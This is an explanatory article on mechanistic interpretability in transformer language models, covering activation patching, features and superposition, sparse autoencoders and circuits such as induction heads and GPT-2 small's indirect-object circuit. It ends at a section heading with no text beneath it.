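# Features and circuits in transformer language models, and what localized task representations show about them

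## How a transformer computes and how its parts are tested

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. Most recent work is on transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models. Researchers describe a transformer in terms of its features, which are the properties of a text that its internal numbers encode, and its circuits, which are the sets of connected parts that produce particular behaviours.

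When a prompt gives a language model a task, through worked examples or a written instruction, a few of the model's internal values (its activations) come to encode that task. Copying them into a run whose prompt never mentions the task can make the model perform it. Later processing also differs between tasks. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Patches of Nonlinearity* that the stored task selects the circuit that handles the rest of the prompt. Researchers disagree about how much such results reveal about how a model computes, because we would expect to find a stored task whether the model runs a different circuit for each task or the same computation on different inputs.

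### From tokens to logits

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table and obtains a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. A stack of layers follows. Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, and every block computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the update at position $i$ in layer $l$, which in slightly simplified notation is

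$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Attn}^{l,h}(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_i^{l-1}$ is the vector the layer receives, $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ stands for the vectors at position $i$ and all earlier positions, and $H$ is the number of attention heads in the layer.

Attention heads move information between positions. The output of one head at position $i$ is

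$$\text{Attn}^{l,h}(X_{\le i}^{l-1}) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^{l-1} W_{OV}$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1, and they determine which positions the head reads. If one weight is near 1, the head takes almost everything from that position. The head computes the weights by comparing the vector at position $i$ with the vector at each candidate position. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from the positions it reads and in what form it writes the copy. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that where a head reads and what it copies are separable. For example, two heads could read the same earlier position, with one copying the name there and the other copying only the fact that it is a name.

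An MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number the function produces is the value of one neuron. That value measures how well the incoming vector matches one learned pattern, and it scales a fixed output vector, which the block adds to the stream.

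After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. And because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too, with one term from every head, one from every MLP block and one from the original token. (Models also rescale the vector at several points, so this split is exact only if one treats the scale as a constant.)

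Because components add their outputs to the stream, a later block can read an early head's output directly, however many layers lie between. Suppose the head adds a vector $o$ and the rest of the stream at that position is $x$. The later block receives $x + o$, and its input matrix $W$ yields $xW + oW$. If $oW$ is close to zero, almost none of the head's output gets through. A single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much longer vector, so components have plenty of room to write where others do not read. What a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative, and attention heads can carry it to later positions but not earlier ones. The architecture therefore allows nearly any component to affect nearly any later one, and finding out which of these connections a model uses takes experiments.

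### Probes, ablations, patches and added vectors

The least invasive experiment is the linear probe, which leaves the model's computation unchanged. To learn whether layer 12 encodes the sentiment of a sentence, a researcher runs the model on positive and negative sentences, saves the layer-12 vectors, and fits a linear classifier, which consists of a direction and a threshold that separate the two groups. The classifier's accuracy on new sentences measures how much the vectors reveal about sentiment. Some of that accuracy may come from what the classifier itself has learned, so some researchers train the same probe on randomized labels for comparison, as Ferrando and colleagues describe.

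Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. Replacing the contribution with zeros is simple, but later parts of the model may never have received zeros there, so performance may drop only because the input is unusual. Replacing it with its average over many prompts is milder but can also fail. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a component whose activations lie on a circle. Their average lies at the centre, where no real activation falls. Using the component's activation from a different prompt avoids this problem.

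That last replacement is already a form of activation patching, the method on which most of the evidence about task representations rests. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. In the clean run the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run it receives "The Colosseum is in". The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation matters for the answer. To put a number on it, let $LD$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of the patch is $LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}$, and dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs puts it on a common scale:

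$$E = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The numbers below are invented and show three patches to the same corrupted run.

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | $LD$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 9 | 12 | −3 | 0 |
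| Patch A | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Patch B | 11 | 14 | −3 | 0 |
| Patch C | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.375 |

Patch A moves the logit difference by 6 out of a possible 8, so it scores 0.75. Patch B raises both logits by 2, as a component that favours city names in general might do. This leaves the difference unchanged, so the patch correctly scores 0. Patch C scores 0.375, although it only lowers the "Rome" logit and leaves the "Paris" logit unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of this false positive and advise checking the individual logits as well.

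They still trust the logit difference more than the alternatives, because components add to the logits. Raising one logit by 2 can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Measures based on the answer's rank are coarser, because they can miss a real contribution that crosses no threshold or give all the credit to whichever contribution happens to cross one. Bigoulaeva and colleagues still rely mainly on rank, arguing that a large patched vector can raise the logits of all tokens together. A difference between two logits would also have cancelled this shared increase.

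The choice of prompts determines what patching can find. With "The Louvre is in" as the other prompt, patching locates the parts that process the landmark. With an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, it locates the parts that respond to the language, and the parts that recall facts may not show up at all. The method of corrupting the prompt also matters. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of factual prompts on GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small model, and patched groups of five neighbouring MLP blocks. When they corrupted the subject of the sentence with random noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped in a similar subject instead, that peak no longer stood out. They suspect that the noise partly breaks the model's normal mechanisms, though they do not call the noise results illusory. A claim that some piece of information is located in one place therefore needs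 to specify how the prompt was corrupted.

Activation addition adds a vector to the residual stream without replacing anything: $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ is a strength that the researcher picks. A common choice for $v$ is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. In one experiment that Ferrando and colleagues cite, subtracting a multiple of a sentiment direction made a model write text of the opposite sentiment. If $v$ is the clean activation minus the corrupted one at the same place, and $\alpha$ is 1, the result is exactly a patch. Other choices can push the model into states that no prompt would produce. Success is then good evidence of what the direction can do, but weaker evidence of what it ordinarily does.

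### Decodable, necessary and sufficient

These experiments support different claims, which papers do not always distinguish. A successful probe shows that an activation contains decodable information. If ablating the activation, or patching a corrupted value into a clean run, breaks a behaviour, the activation is necessary for that behaviour. If patching a clean value into a corrupted run restores the behaviour, the activation is sufficient for it in that context.

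A model may make little or no use of information that can be decoded from its activations. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer models with one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets. Probes recovered the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the directions that carried depth did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while blocking a randomly chosen connection lowered it by 0.014. However, further interventions inside the attention computation indicated that the decodable directions do influence the head, so a model may stay accurate after losing a direction that it normally uses.

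A much larger model shows a similar gap. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B converse with partners at four levels of expertise. A probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8, with 0.79 accuracy against 0.25 for guessing. Patching in the difference between two levels at layer 8 moved a readout in the last layer by only 1% of the full amount. The same kind of patch moved it by 86% at layer 36 and by more than 90% at layer 40, by which point the probe's accuracy had fallen to near chance. Some of that rise is built into the design, since a patch at the readout layer itself must move the readout by about 100%. The near-zero effect at layer 8 is harder to explain away, though it comes from 28 synthetic dialogues and one model, and the readout is itself a probe.

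For task representations, the clearest example of the difference between decoding a task and causing its performance is a test on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026). With 250 prompts from each of two tasks, a full probe distinguished the tasks perfectly, and randomly chosen directions scored 0.825 on average. The direction with by far the strongest effect under intervention scored only 0.540, where chance is 0.5. Prompts for different tasks differ in wording, so almost any measurement of the activations will separate them. Decoding which task a model has received is therefore very weak evidence of having found what makes it perform that task.

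A poor probe score does not rule out a causal role either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Patching activations in the middle layers flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. Activations in the final layer were easy to decode but had no effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the features closest to the direction of a true-or-false probe were poor guides to behaviour. Features selected by both their closeness to that direction and how active they were flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often.

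A component can also be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that works only if two others, A and B, both supply the right input. Patching a clean A into a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong, but patching a corrupted A into a clean run breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If either input is enough by itself, the results are reversed, and A is sufficient but not necessary. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. When researchers disable certain heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads take over part of the work, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss. Ablation then understates the removed head's contribution. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, infers from an unchanged output after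 patching that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but patching an activation that supplies one of two required inputs would give the same result.

Showing that an activation is sufficient to restore an answer does not fully show where the model computes that answer. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer because its saved value already includes the head's contribution. The same reasoning applies to a stored task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues take activations from the end of an instruction and patch them into a run that contains only a filler token and the query. If the model then answers correctly, those activations are sufficient to supply the instruction, though every later layer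 is still available to act on it. Testing whether the model needs those activations when it can also read the full instruction requires a patch in the opposite direction.

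## What a feature is

When a patch restores an answer, the researcher knows that the copied activation mattered, but not what it encoded. A single activation may encode many things at once, such as the language of the text and the grammatical number of a noun. Researchers call each such piece of information a feature.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that weights connect them into circuits. They called the claim speculative. Their examples came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons each respond to curves at a particular orientation, and neurons in later layers combine these curve detectors into detectors for circles and spirals. Their glossary defines a feature as any single number that depends on the input. In a network, they treat a feature as a direction, which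 is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer or, in the simplest case, a single neuron.

Later papers use "feature" for at least four different things. Suppose a model is given "The keys to the cabinet" and has to continue with "are". A feature can be a property of the text that a person can identify without examining the model, such as the subject being plural. It can also be a direction in activation space, here a vector $d$ whose dot product with the activation is high for plural subjects and low for singular ones. A third meaning is one unit of a learned dictionary, which is a list of directions that a training procedure extracts from millions of activations. Researchers often call such a unit a latent, and it may not match any concept people have a word for. Finally, a feature can be a variable in the model's computation, such as a value that an early layer sets and a later layer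 uses to raise the logit of "are".

A property can be decodable from a model's activations without the model needing it, as with the depth directions in Sharma and colleagues' bracket models. A definition based on human concepts also leaves out anything a model has learned that people have not discovered. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They also reject defining a feature as "any function of the input", because a mixture such as "cat plus car" would then count as much as "cat" does. They loosely define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular.

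### Directions and superposition

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode features as directions. An activation $x$ is then a weighted sum,

$$x = \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is the strength with which it is present. The strengths can depend on the text in complicated ways. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear.

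Elhage and colleagues expect models to represent features as directions because each neuron starts by taking the dot product of its input and its weights, and this one step can pick out a feature that lies along a direction. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

But a plain sum of concepts loses their arrangement. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector because they contain the same words. Separate directions for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" would fix this, but the model would need one for every pairing of a word with a position. They argue that networks instead combine word vectors with position vectors by a systematic rule. They edited representations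 according to that rule and made a network given text about a clever doctor and a lawyer behave as if the lawyer were the clever one.

The directions are harder to find because not every feature has its own neuron. One InceptionV1 neuron, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They seem to be a bigger problem in language models. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation. There is even less reason to look at single coordinates in the residual stream, since rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give a model that behaves identically.

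One possible explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A model can use these directions to store the extra features, with some interference between them.

Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Place three features at 120 degrees to each other:

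$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its strength. The readout takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This is the toy model that Elhage and colleagues study, with its bias set to zero.

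| Active features (strength 1) | $x$ | Dot products with $d_1, d_2, d_3$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference and the readout is perfect. When two are active, each is read out at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active.

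Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others. The expected squared error of the readout is then $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. The alternative is to give two features their own perpendicular dimensions and always guess the average for the third, which gives an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.05$, the error is about 0.004 with superposition and 0.048 with the alternative. At $p = 0.5$, the errors are 0.56 and 0.25. They are equal at $p = 1/3$, so superposition works better when features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

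Trained networks behave in a similar way. Elhage and colleagues trained a small model to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how far such results apply to real networks. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* notes that polysemantic neurons in real models suggest superposition but do not prove it.

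### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

If a model does use superposition, nobody knows in advance which directions it uses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover them from saved activations. In the notation of the residual stream above, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = f(x)\, W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

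The encoder compares the activation $x$ with one learned pattern per latent, and the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the level at which each latent switches on. The function $\sigma$, often ReLU, sets negative results to zero. This gives $f(x)$, a long list of non-negative numbers, most of which should be zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results and a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

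Training minimizes a loss. In its standard form this is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes differences between the activation and its reconstruction. This term alone would not be enough to find features, because an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions could reconstruct $x$ perfectly by using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part. The second term penalizes the total activity of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to compensate. TopK, a popular variant, keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each activation and does not need the second term.

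To interpret a latent, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they share, or have a language model do so. However, the loss doesn't measure whether a latent is meaningful or how the original model uses its direction. The method therefore depends on a sparse description of the activations also being the correct one.

### The weak and strong feature hypotheses

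In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all of them are. He considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. He separates both from the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. A large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model only if both the strong version and this assumption were true. Some AI safety proposals depend on such a catalogue, since they involve listing every feature and checking that none is dangerous.

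Smith questions what would count as a single meaning. "Dog" could be one simple concept or a collection of breeds, and it is hard to say whether "greyhound" is a separate feature or a variation. Smith also suspects that useful variables may correspond to nothing in the text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which makes sense only to someone who understands the program. If a language model had a similar variable, a researcher who looked only at the passages that activate it would probably find it baffling.

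He also doubts that larger dictionaries bring more understanding. For example, a model might encode three colours and three shapes using six directions, but a large SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". This can reduce the penalty in the loss above. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and both have strength 1, two separate latents add a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" latent of length 1 has activity $\sqrt2$, so it gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one latent for every training example, which would explain nothing.

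Smith's most far-reaching objection is that a system can have knowledge that isn't explicitly represented anywhere in it. A chess program may choose a strong move because it came out best in a search hundreds of moves deep, and no single place in the program contains the reasons. He would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, and uses the example only to show that such knowledge is possible. If much of a model's knowledge is like this, circuits come first and features are sometimes their by-product, which reverses the order in *Zoom In*.

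These arguments are reasons the strong hypothesis might fail in language models, but they do not show that it does. In the discussion under the essay, Smith adds that the strong hypothesis makes a testable prediction, that SAEs that are wide enough and well tuned should converge on one true set of features. He knew of no evidence that they do, even in toy models.

### Do SAEs converge on one set of features?

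Several groups have tested this since. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so its dictionary had been incomplete. The 1,536-latent SAE had a latent for "make sure" with no close match in the 768-latent SAE. On text where that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

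Other latents in the larger SAEs overlapped with those already in the smaller ones. Part of this overlap was feature splitting, in which a general latent becomes several specific ones. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, that became three, for letters, digits and encoded text. But some large-SAE latents resembled several small-SAE latents at once, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". To examine these, they trained a second SAE on the latent directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini chose the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in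 the directions, so these decompositions are far from exact.

Even two dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights and paired up their latents. They counted a latent as shared if both its encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of them. SAEs with 131,072 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in any of the others. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a latent can be interpretable and still not appear in another run. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents,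 while longer training and the older ReLU design increased the fraction shared.

Splitting can also make a latent misleading. In feature absorption, which Paulo and Belrose describe from earlier work, a general latent such as "starts with the letter L" does not activate on "lion" because a latent specific to that word activates instead. A researcher who relied on the general latent would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the word's first letter.

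Some features may span more than one direction. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which a group of GPT-2 latents together placed the days of the week around a circle, which needs two dimensions. An SAE could cover the circle with seven latents, one for each day, or with some other number at different angles, and no one choice need fit the data best. Paulo and Belrose suggest that such features may be one reason why different runs produce different latents.

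Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, compared with the 30% and 42% above. Most of the difference probably comes from the model and the smaller dictionary of 16,384 latents, since both groups found that the matching procedure made little difference. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

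The unstable latents contributed little to either the reconstruction or the model's next-word predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because the unstable ones are active less often, and removing the stable ones still did far more harm to both. The descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned fragments of words (38.9% contained the word "substring", against 11.3% for stable latents). As a group, though, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs were apparently dividing up the same region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new SAE from the latents that recurred most, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

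Recurrence does not guarantee that a dictionary is complete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some were much rarer than others, as they are in real text, it recovered 43%, and three other designs recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most common features. All four still explained about 71% of the variance, so a reconstruction score is a poor measure of how many features an SAE has found.

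They also trained SAEs on real models while holding some of the weights at or near random values. These did almost as well as normal SAEs on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. However, the mildest restriction still let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. If SAE latents generally stayed near their starting points, latents from independent runs would hardly ever match, but most of Gerasimov and colleagues' latents did. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on the tests than on every latent that passes them.

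SAE researchers have mostly responded by lowering their expectations of the method. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task at hand, and Paulo and Belrose treat an SAE's features as one useful way of dividing up activation space. Smith thinks the weak hypothesis is probably enough to make SAEs worthwhile, provided the aim is to find examples of something in a model and not to prove its absence. That seems right to me on this evidence.

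If intervening on a direction has the expected effect, the evidence supports the claim that the model encodes the property in question as that direction. It does not establish how many features the model has, and a missing dictionary entry does not show that the model lacks that feature.

### What a list of features leaves out

Even a perfect dictionary would describe only what an activation contains, not how the model computed it. Smith gives the example of a latent that is active on Arabic text. It might depend only on Arabic letters or also on grammar, and its direction does not show which. In the residual stream, the direction also does not identify the component responsible, because the SAE's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks.

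Identifying a feature's direction also doesn't show how the model uses the feature, because any later component could read it and several might use it for different purposes. Patching or removing the feature shows whether it affects the output, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the same effect can fit several accounts of what the feature does.

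Olah and colleagues used weights as well as activations to argue that their curve detectors detect curves. They traced the weights from earlier line and curve detectors to see how the network builds each one, and checked that the later neurons that use it detect shapes containing curves. They then set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it closely mimicked the original. A stored task needs the same kind of analysis, because finding its direction does not show which heads wrote it or which later components act on it. Identifying those requires tracing the connections between the model's parts.

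## What a circuit is

A circuit is the part of a model's computation that causes a particular behaviour. To describe it, researchers write the model as a computation graph, in which the nodes are values that the model computes between input and output, and the edges show which values feed into which others. The circuit is a subgraph, meaning some of the nodes and the edges between them.

This definition doesn't specify what the nodes are. Olah and colleagues (2020) used features as the nodes and the weights between them as the edges. In InceptionV1, the weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, with strong positive weights along the curve. The grid shows how the network detects a longer curve by finding short pieces of it. Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each,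 the weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

Transformers brought another difficulty because most of their components communicate only through the residual stream and have no stored weights between them. Elhage and colleagues (2021) showed that multiplying one component's output matrix by another's input matrix gives "virtual weights", which measure how much of the first component's output the second can read. They used whole attention heads as units of analysis, as did many later researchers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretability in the Wild* that their circuits are coarser than Olah's because the nodes are model components rather than features. A circuit of this kind shows which heads acted on which others, but researchers need further experiments to learn what information passed between them. Some researchers have since returned to using features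 as nodes, which they find with SAEs.

### Induction heads

The simplest well-understood circuit in a language model consists of two attention heads. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next, assuming each word is one token.

A head computes a query from the vector at its own position and a key from the vector at each candidate position. The larger the dot product of the query with a key, the more the head attends to that key's position. In the first step of the circuit, a previous-token head at "Lovelace" attends to the word before it and adds to the stream the information that the preceding word is "Ada". In the second step, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, computes a query at the second "Ada" that matches keys carrying this information. The head therefore attends to "Lovelace" and raises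 the logit of that word.

The circuit needs two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that "Lovelace" and the second "Ada" share no information at the start, so a single head has nothing to match. Here the earlier head changes the later head's keys, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. An earlier head can also change a later head's queries (Q-composition), which likewise affects where that head reads, or its values (V-composition), which affects what it copies.

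Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour, not by this mechanism. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the head cannot succeed by memorizing which words tend to follow each other. Olsson and colleagues also propose that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They support this in small models without MLP blocks by ablating the heads. In large models, their evidence is mainly that the heads and the improvement appear at the same point in training, but another cause could explain both.

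### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Before 2022, much of the research had located single components. That year, according to Bau Lab's course page *Circuit Discovery*, researchers began to trace entire circuits for a task. The most studied case is from Wang and colleagues. GPT-2 small receives the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure gives the answer: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

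GPT-2 small is good at this task. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, it gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. The task is still used as a test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, probably lower because the correct name had to score higher than every other word, not just the other name.

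Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backward, using a method they call path patching. An ordinary patch to one head changes the input of every later component, so it cannot distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through other heads. Path patching isolates the direct effect of a head $h$ on a later part $r$:

1. Run the original sentence and a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations of both.
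2. Run the original again with $h$ set to its value from the three-name version and all other heads held at their original values. Record the input that $r$ would receive.
3. Run the original once more, changing only the input of $r$ to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

If the difference drops, $h$ normally helps the model through its direct connection to $r$. This procedure identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. In the table, 5.9 means head 9 of layer 5, counting from zero.

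| Group | Heads | Active at | Mainly reads from | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Records that "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it was |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
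| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | Take over if the name movers fail |

The circuit first detects the repeated name. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend straight to the first one. The induction heads attend to "went", because the previous-token heads have recorded there that "John" came before it. An induction head would normally raise the logit of "went" at this point. Here its output has a different use, as a pointer to where the first "John" was. (Heads 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10 fit their groups only loosely, and Wang and colleagues call them fuzzy.)

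At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads collect this signal from the second "John" and write it into the stream, where it alters the queries of the name movers. S stands for the subject, John. Wang and colleagues tested what the signal contains by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. One alteration inverted the information about position, as if the first "John" had stood where "Mary" was. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". Inverting the information about which name to avoid lowered it only to 1.77, and inverting both gave −3.16. A simple sum fits the results with a mean error of 7% of the original difference:

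$$LD \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. The variable $t$ is defined the same way for the name signal, but can also be 0, for an unrelated name. The heads therefore rely more on the position of the repeated name than on the name itself.

The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues applied each head's $W_{OV}$ matrix to the vectors of many names. The input name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

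The researchers found the backup heads by accident, when knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. They suspect the backups come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but did not test this.

The circuit does not explain the MLP blocks, which stayed active throughout. Removing the first block reversed the model's preference between the names. Removing any other single block had little effect, but removing all the others together gave a logit difference of −1.1. The 26 heads therefore depend on processing that the circuit leaves out.

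### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

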